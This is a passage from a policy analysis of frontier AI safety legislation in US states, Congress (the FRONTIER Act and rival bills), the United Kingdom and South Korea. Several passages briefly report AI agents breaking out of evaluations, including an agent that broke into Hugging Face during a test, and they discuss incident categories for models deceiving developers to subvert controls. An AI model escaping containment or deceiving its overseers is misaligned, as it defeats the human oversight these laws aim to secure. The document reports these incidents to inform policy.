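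Legislators also had more popular AI bills to choose from. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 bills centered on chatbots in 30 states early in 2026. In Utah, a companion chatbot bill and two measures on sexual deepfakes advanced while HB 286 remained on the calendar, according to Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*. Including a child-safety plan may attract support to a frontier bill, but a legislator who cares mainly about children can instead vote for a chatbot bill that doesn't address catastrophic risks.

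Another objection is that laws in a few large states are enough, because once California requires Acme to publish its framework, anyone in Utah or Tennessee can read it too. This objection is strong against a near copy like the Massachusetts bill. It is weaker against HB 286, whose rules on stolen weights and child safety went beyond California's, and weaker still against an audit requirement. It is unclear how many legislators reasoned this way, since there is rarely a record of why a bill stalled in committee.

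CSIS's more general explanation is that modest bills that mirror industry practice become law and heavier ones fail. That fits California, where SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, but it fits Utah and Illinois poorly. Utah's HB 286 died even though it required no audit and borrowed most of its text from a law already in force. Illinois's SB 315 did require an audit, and it passed with no votes against it in the Illinois House. On this evidence, a bill's content mattered less than whether the majority party's leaders wanted to pass it, and in Utah the White House gave those leaders a reason not to.

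### After the November 2026 elections

The November 3 elections changed who those leaders are in several states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained six governorships for a total of 30, their first majority since 2011, and took full control of six more state governments. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general enforce the framework laws in the states that have them, but none of these five states has such a law yet.

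The election results are not clear evidence of broad support for safety frameworks. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. That answer could reflect anger about a data center's effect on electricity bills or worry about a model escaping control. Many of the winning candidates promised action on data centers and digital surveillance. Full Democratic control does not guarantee a framework law either, as the slow progress of the Massachusetts bill shows. Two of the most developed bills outside the three states came from Republicans.

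Utah may well be the first test in 2027. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia openly criticized AI interests' election spending while running for the state Senate. He beat the sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent in the Republican primary on June 23. The result suggests that defying the White House on AI had not ruined his standing with Republican voters, though many factors affect a primary and this one doesn't prove that voters wanted HB 286.

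Governor Cox has moved in the same direction. In September he wrote an open letter asking Congress for mandatory incident reporting, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluation of advanced models. FOX 13's *Gov. Cox calls on AI framework* quotes him as wanting a "national floor — not a ceiling", with states free to do more. Rascon's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* notes that the letter put him at odds with Trump, who said the same day that the country already had the guardrails it needed. Neither report mentions a duty to publish a safety framework, so Cox is likely, but not certain, to support a new version of HB 286.

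Fiefia told Axios that he would keep working on AI policy in the Senate. He also co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative from Vermont, through which he can share bill text with legislators in other states. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it an open question whether he would introduce another frontier bill in 2027. If he does, it will start in the Senate but also have to pass the House, where the last one stopped.

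## What would the bills before the US Congress require?

Governor Cox's letter to Congress requested rules that several members were already drafting. None of their proposals had become law by December 1, 2026. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Like California's law, it would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A federal official would also set minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain. Most of the other federal proposals on frontier AI would not require developers to publish a framework.

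### From one large draft to separate bills

On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft was 269 pages long and had four titles. Only the first dealt with frontier AI governance. The others covered the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation.

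The frontier title's rules on frameworks and transparency reports closely tracked those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft used California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and protected employees who reported violations. It also required audits by licensed verifiers every six months and would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

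The federal transparency and audit requirements would also have been temporary, expiring after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers would have had up to a year to arrange their first audit, so Congress might have had only about two years of results when deciding whether to renew the requirements.

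Two technology trade associations supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO objected to its limits on state law. Hendrix reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu's opposition was a bad sign for a bill that needed votes from both parties, because he had worked with Obernolte on an earlier bipartisan task force.

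The draft was also so long that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The sponsors therefore divided most of it into eleven bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena reports that in July the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, which did not include that bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act on July 23 to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it.

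The new bill was stricter than the draft in some ways. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of large developers. However, the bill left out the draft's whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes it for giving employees no way to report a violation. An employee could still report a critical safety incident, since the bill lets any member of the public do so, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing her for it.

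### What the framework would have to contain

Section 4 of the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The duty would begin one year after enactment or 90 days after the developer first passed the bill's thresholds for revenue and AI spending, whichever came later. The framework would have to apply to all of the developer's frontier models and cover nine topics: the use of widely accepted methods, capability thresholds, assessments against those thresholds, decisions on deployment and internal use, outside assessment of risks and safeguards, updates, the security of model weights, incident response, and internal governance.

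The federal list has no separate entry for two of the ten matters that Illinois lists: the risk from a company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight, and the safeguards themselves. The omission of safeguards looks accidental, because two items on the federal list refer to "such mitigation" as though an earlier item had covered it. The bill's definition of a framework does include protocols to mitigate catastrophic risks, so a court would probably not let a developer leave its safeguards out.

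The bill would require Acme to explain how it decides whether to release a model, but would not prescribe the decision. This section would not require Acme to commit to withholding any model. If Acme's framework did rule out releasing a model, though, releasing it would break the law, as under the state laws.

As in California, the developer would have to review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore weaken its promises before explaining why. The federal bill has a possible remedy that California's law lacks.

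### Minimum requirements set by a federal official

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would have 180 days from enactment to propose regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, take public comments and issue the regulations. The regulations would have to address everything section 4 requires of a framework, and the official would review them every year.

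California's SB 53 contains no equivalent. It lists topics for developers to address and leaves it to them how well they do so. A federal regulation could require Acme to justify its threshold with evidence, and Acme would then struggle to defend a threshold of nineteen networks out of twenty. The regulation might also set the threshold itself, though the bill does not clearly authorize that.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements by a deadline. The June draft would only have authorized the Secretary of Commerce to set minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

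If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the regulations would be due by August 28, and large developers would have to publish their frameworks by March 1, 2028. Developers would therefore have about six months to make their frameworks comply with the regulations. If the official missed the deadline, which is common with federal regulations, developers would still have to publish on time, but they would have only the list of nine items to follow.

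Delay seems quite likely. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that the bill creates the office only through one line in its definitions. In its first 180 days, the office would also have to write rules for licensing verifiers, decide which changes to a model or framework count as significant, and set up the system for receiving incident reports.

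The bill also differs from its sponsors' account of it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but section 4 never requires developers to conform to them. Section 4's civil penalty applies to violations of "this section", whereas the power to write the regulations is in section 3. A court might well read the two sections together, but Acme's lawyers could argue that the penalty doesn't cover a failure to meet the minimum requirements. Adding one sentence to the bill would remove that argument.

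The strongest reason for doubt is that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and an administration that prefers voluntary measures could choose someone who would only restate the nine items as a regulation. The power to set minimum requirements is worth having, but its value depends on the Under Secretary. The choice of Under Secretary matters more under the July version of the bill, which would also bar states from imposing new duties of the same kind.

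California may soon gain such a power. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on November 18 Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards. The recommendations would need new legislation or rules to take effect.

### Reports to the public and to the government

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, would have to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover practical matters such as languages and intended uses, as well as each assessment of catastrophic risk, its results, and the role of third parties. The bill sets no later start date for this duty, so it seems to apply from enactment, a year before the first frameworks would be due. A developer that deployed a model confidentially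 for security reasons could delay publication, but would have to send the report to the Under Secretary when it deployed the model.

The bill's rule against false statements is narrower than the Illinois act's. It covers only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, so it would not cover a press release falsely claiming that the developer follows its framework.

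The redaction rules are broader than California's because a developer could also remove material to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A framework consists largely of descriptions of such mechanisms, so researchers and journalists could see less than under California's rules. To guard against abuse, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, which California does not require.

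Critical safety incidents would fall into four categories:

- unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of model weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, on the same terms as in Illinois

Only the second category requires actual harm. A developer would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had yet misused them, as under Utah's bill but unlike in California and Illinois. It would have to report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

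The "loss of control" category could plausibly cover an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, in which an agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The bill does not define loss of control or exclude incidents that begin in a test. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models. This would be useful because a duty to report an escape within three days does little to prevent escapes.

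Every three months, large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They could propose another reasonable schedule if the Under Secretary agreed to it, much as Utah's office would have had to under HB 286. Only staff who needed the information could see these summaries. From 2028, Congress and the president would receive a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents.

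Finally, a large developer would have to register and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The disclosures would resemble those in Illinois, but a privately held company would also have to name everyone who had owned at least 5 percent of it in the previous five years. The Under Secretary would publish the list of registered companies. The government would not approve or refuse anyone, so this would not be a licensing system.

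### Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act outline

Trahan's summary of a revised FRONTIER Act was one of two further proposals that appeared on November 19, after the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would widen the duty to report incidents, subject companies to audits, and require them to disclose information about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with little human help. It would leave stricter state laws in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. A week later she had not released bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

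The other was an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces that the bill would "mandate safety frameworks", incident reporting and greater transparency, with penalties, emergency powers and freedom for states to do more. The announcement does not commit the sponsors to making companies publish their frameworks. It would be surprising if they left publication out, but little is settled, as the outline is still open for comment and Beyer said they were continuing to seek advice on the text.

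Maloy backed the proposal nine months after the White House opposed a frontier AI bill in Utah, her state. She said the proposal would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

An unrelated Senate bill with the same short name, the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), would restrict which AI models federal agencies may use.

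### Bills that do not rely on frameworks

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The program's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

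This design has a clear advantage over a framework law, because the government would find out for itself whether Acme's model could break into a network instead of relying on Acme's choice of test. But the public would have no published promises to compare with Acme's conduct, and Acme would have no stated plan for responding to bad results. The bill leaves much of that to a second stage. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a recommendation for permanent oversight, which could include standards, licensing or a new agency. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligent AI, welcomes the fact that the bill allows even nationalization as an option.

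Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The kill switch bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. It covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

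Jacobs and Beyer had also introduced a transparency bill in March with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) presents it as a response to how little the public knows about the data, training and testing behind AI models. Disclosure of that kind covers what a company has already done and doesn't commit it to future actions, as a framework does.

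| Proposal | Would it require a published framework? | Latest known status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Yes | Discussion draft, since divided into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, with federal minimum requirements | Introduced and referred to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | No reported change to this duty | Summary only, with no bill text |
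| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | It would require a framework, but publication is not settled | Outline only |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No, it relies on government testing | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, it relies on shutdown powers | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | No, it requires disclosures about models | Introduced in the House, March 2026 |

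Some Democrats want to go much further. Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes this as a written plan, not an introduced bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Neither proposal depends on companies publishing frameworks, and banning superintelligent AI would remove the need for a framework covering it.

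### Progress by early December

The FRONTIER Act moved more slowly than its sponsors wanted. Subramanyam pressed for a markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it, in September. On September 17, Obernolte still hoped the bill would get its first hearing when the House returned in November. He thought the separate bills could then be combined for a floor vote in December.

The November hearing may not have taken place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), from November 29, describes the bill as still being rewritten, which makes a December vote very unlikely. The AI hearings that Lau and colleagues list for early December concern the chipmaker Nvidia and its sales to China.

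Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that his kill switch bill could still pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and it would have to go through committee again.

### What the Democratic majorities change

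Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is due to become speaker in January, and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats. Trahan also gains influence because she sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose agenda Democrats will now control.

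The new majority makes a federal framework law more likely to get a hearing and a vote in the House, and probably also changes its content. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Trahan's revision already moves toward Lieu's position, which risks losing Obernolte and the Republican votes he might bring.

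Congress has not decided whether to create a special committee for AI. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel in the House, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for party leader on December 1 to Chuck Schumer, who has not given his view. A panel with power over legislation could spare the next large AI bill from going through eight committees, as the June draft would have had to, though a panel would do much less if it could only hold hearings.

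House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. As an informal group, it cannot send a bill to the floor.

The Senate and the White House are the larger obstacles. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be at least 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats' confirmed total, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than their confirmed total. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under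 divided government.

A veto is a serious possibility. Tam notes in *United States* that the administration has largely favored voluntary safeguards. In March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bill that added federal duties while leaving stricter state laws in place would give the president little of what he asked for. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered him more on that point, but House Democrats now have the votes to insist on different terms.

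## Why has the United Kingdom not passed a frontier AI law?

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023. In July 2024 it elected a Labour government whose manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026, that government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Ministers never withdrew the promise, but they delayed the bill to align with the United States, then planned to combine it with rules on copyright. By late 2026 they were relying on voluntary testing, cybersecurity law and diplomacy.

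### From the Bletchley summit to the King's Speech

Labour inherited a voluntary system from the Conservatives. Before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The summit also led to what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The Seoul commitments, which Britain helped arrange six months later, also relied on companies' promises.

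Ministers set out their legislative plans in the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the start of each parliamentary session. In July 2024, King Charles announced that the new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful AI models. The accompanying list of bills included no AI bill.

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned law would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. The *Guardian* later reported that companies would also have had to hand over their models to AISI for testing.

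The government never published a draft, so it is unclear whether the bill would have required developers to publish frameworks. A law that made all the Seoul commitments binding would have required this, because publishing a framework is one of them. But the reports emphasized testing, and a bill focused on testing would have been more like the Hawley–Blumenthal proposal in the US Senate than California's SB 53. Kyle never made clear in public whether AISI could have stopped the release of a model that did badly in its tests.

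### How the bill slipped

Ministers planned to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025, the *Guardian* reported that they had delayed it until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June, the *Guardian* reported a longer delay. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, now wanted to introduce a "comprehensive" bill in the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety.

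That session is now under way without such a bill. Kanishka Narayan, who later became minister for AI, told MPs in February 2026 that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer on a website that republishes parliamentary records. Under this approach, a medical regulator would deal with an AI tool that reads scans, and a financial regulator with one that approves loans. This is a sensible way to handle most AI products, but it doesn't suit a model that can break into any company's network, because that danger exists before anyone puts the model to a particular use. The manifesto had promised rules for such models.

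According to Westminster Brief, Narayan listed three ways the government was making AI development responsible in May: AISI, a growing industry of private AI assurance firms, and regulation at the point of use. None of these places a safety duty on frontier developers.

### Washington and economic growth

The best-documented reason for the first delay is the British government's wish to stay close to the United States. Britain has no frontier developer comparable to the largest American ones, so a British law would mostly bind foreign companies, whose government might object.

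Events in 2026 made this caution look less rewarding. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the newest models. By October 12, AISI had resumed its tests, including those of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain had delayed its law partly to please Washington, but still lost access for a time. A law might not have prevented that, since an American company cannot easily obey a British order to share a model if its own government forbids it. But a law could have given Britain something to bargain with, such as the power to keep untested models off its market.

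Growth policy also favoured a light approach to regulation. The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, according to the trade association techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026). Some of the opposition supported this approach. Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer, praised it in February as proportionate in "a global battle".

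Supporters of a bill reply that people and businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this argument in November, citing OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure is the total possible gain from AI, not the share that depends on safety rules, so it is weak evidence for the committee's argument. The growth objection is still weak, because a framework law modeled on SB 53 would apply to a handful of very large companies that already publish frameworks for California, and almost no British business would have to do anything.

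### The copyright dispute

Copyright made the wider bill much harder to write. In December 2024, the government proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers protested, and in 2025 the House of Lords held up a data bill for months over the issue. The resulting act required ministers to produce a report on copyright and AI, which Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, published on March 18, 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Once ministers had tied AI safety to copyright, a rule on testing a few companies' models had to wait for a settlement between the technology and creative industries.

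Narayan later used copyright as a reason not to legislate at all. At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked lawyers about Narayan's claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on its own material or on material it has licensed. If it copies material without permission, it risks a lawsuit from the owners but usually not a criminal charge. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting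 that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

The Getty case also shows why Narayan's argument does not justify going without a safety law. Copyright law may discourage a company from training a model in London, but it does not make a model trained in California safer when people use it in London.

### What AISI can do without a law

Ministers could point to results from voluntary testing. In February 2026, the government told the Lords that AISI had run more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months against "clear red lines", including models copying themselves and deceiving people, according to the debate record at Parallel Parliament (2026). AISI is also better funded than its American counterpart, whose budget of about $10 million a year is roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*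 (2026).

A red line has little effect if nobody has the power to act when a model crosses it. AISI has no statutory right to see a model and cannot order a company to change or withhold one. AISI's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as a research organization within a government department. Kyle's plan to make it an arm's-length body has not been carried out.

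One advantage of the voluntary system is that companies may share more with friendly researchers than with a regulator that could fine them. This is a good reason to keep AISI's research separate from enforcement, as the Commons committee later proposed, but Britain may still need an enforcer.

### Private members' bills and campaigns

Members of either House of Parliament who are not ministers can introduce their own bills, but these rarely pass without government support. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the best-known one on AI in November 2023. It covered AI in general. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and required businesses that use AI to appoint a responsible officer, but it would not have made frontier developers publish safety frameworks. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the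 election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and it again failed to become law before the session ended.

Other members pressed for action on the most powerful systems. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The same month, the campaign group ControlAI announced that more than 100 parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked ministers how they would keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

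Labour MP Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on September 8, the day Sobel was due to present the bill, that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Because a ban and a framework law address different concerns, rejecting Sobel's bill did not commit ministers to rejecting a law like California's.

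### The September update and the human rights report

Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, appeared on September 7, after AI agents had broken out of tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI over the summer. He listed new security guidance, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and £115 million for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents, but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

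Narayan's account of the incidents helps to explain the omission. He argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" them. If so, the companies needed to follow known advice, and ministers could treat the problem as one of cybersecurity. But the same facts support a legal duty at least as well, because some of the world's best-funded developers had failed to follow that advice when it was voluntary. Narayan also acknowledged that the affected organizations had met their own countries' cybersecurity standards, which suggests that better defenses alone would not be enough.

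The cyber bill places its main duties on potential victims. If Acme's model attacked a British hospital, the hospital might have to report the attack within 24 hours and could be fined for poor security. The bill would not require Acme to publish or follow a framework.

A week later, on September 14, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report recommends a dedicated AI act and a single statutory body covering every sector (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). That body could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so its proposed act would cover far more than frontier models.

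Ludlam and her co-authors, lawyers at Brabners, doubt that one regulator could understand uses as different as healthcare and legal services. This is a fair objection to a regulator for all AI, but a much weaker one to a body that oversees only frontier models, because the same few models bring the same dangerous abilities to every sector. The government's reply was due by November 14, but the lawyers' article, published on November 17, still describes it as expected.

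### From "legislate wherever necessary" to the Manchester Compact

Narayan did not commit to a law or rule one out through the autumn. On September 23, he wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). On October 12, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, which they had already promised in Seoul. He announced no penalty for breaking that promise.

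The measures he announced that day concerned the cyber bill and the rules around it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes plans to explore how operators could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, including cases where an AI system escapes human oversight. A duty to report near misses would go further than the American state laws, because most of the incident categories in those laws require actual harm. But ministers had not decided who would have to report. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objecting that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

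Byrne's committee opened an inquiry the next day. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. The evidence showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and decides for itself whether it has met it.

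The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on November 18 and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a release.

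This would be far stricter than California's law. Acme could not set its own threshold at nineteen networks out of twenty, and the regulator could stop the release before any harm occurred. The committee's list of ten gaps includes the lack of mandatory safety assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It does not include the lack of a published framework, probably because a regulator with these powers would depend less on public promises.

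Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded to some of these concerns on November 30. AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July, according to a *Financial Times* passage quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. By the time he responded, he had a letter from AISI's directors, who believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. A cyberattack had also just disrupted Britain's welfare ministry, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI advances.

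Burnham proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and keeping AI in the hands of people who will use it well. Openness and verification are also central to the American framework laws. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents the four principles as the basis for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 will agree when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the cyber bill, but he did not announce a frontier AI bill.

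Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would accept these principles, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI for safety work. The prime minister answered that people at the labs had told him that "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That should make a British law easier to pass, as the companies' support did in Illinois. But Burnham is using the labs' view to seek a global agreement first, and President Trump, whose country is the most important one to persuade, has dismissed the need for guardrails.

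## Which Asian laws place safety duties on frontier developers?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is the clearest example. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their models' risks and to send the results to a government minister. It does not appear to require them to publish anything about this work. China also relies on filings, but mainly to control what public chatbots say. Vietnam's AI law sorts systems by risk and fits general-purpose models poorly.

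### One article in a law about industry

South Korea's National Assembly passed the act on December 26, 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), gives January 21, 2025, as the enactment date. The day before the act took effect, the president signed the enforcement decree, which supplies details such as the computing threshold.

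Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials called the frontier safety duty a world first. That claim is hard to defend, because California's SB 53 had already been in force for three weeks and the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024.

Most of the Korean act concerns industry growth. The official list of contents from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which administers the act, includes articles on startups, data centers, training data and AI clusters. Article 32 contains the safety duty for the largest systems. Other articles cover the labeling of AI-generated content and "high-impact AI", meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hospitals, loan decisions and nuclear plants. Even a small hiring tool that is far from the frontier can count as high-impact. Korean debate about the act is often about the labeling and high-impact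 rules.

### Which models does Article 32 cover?

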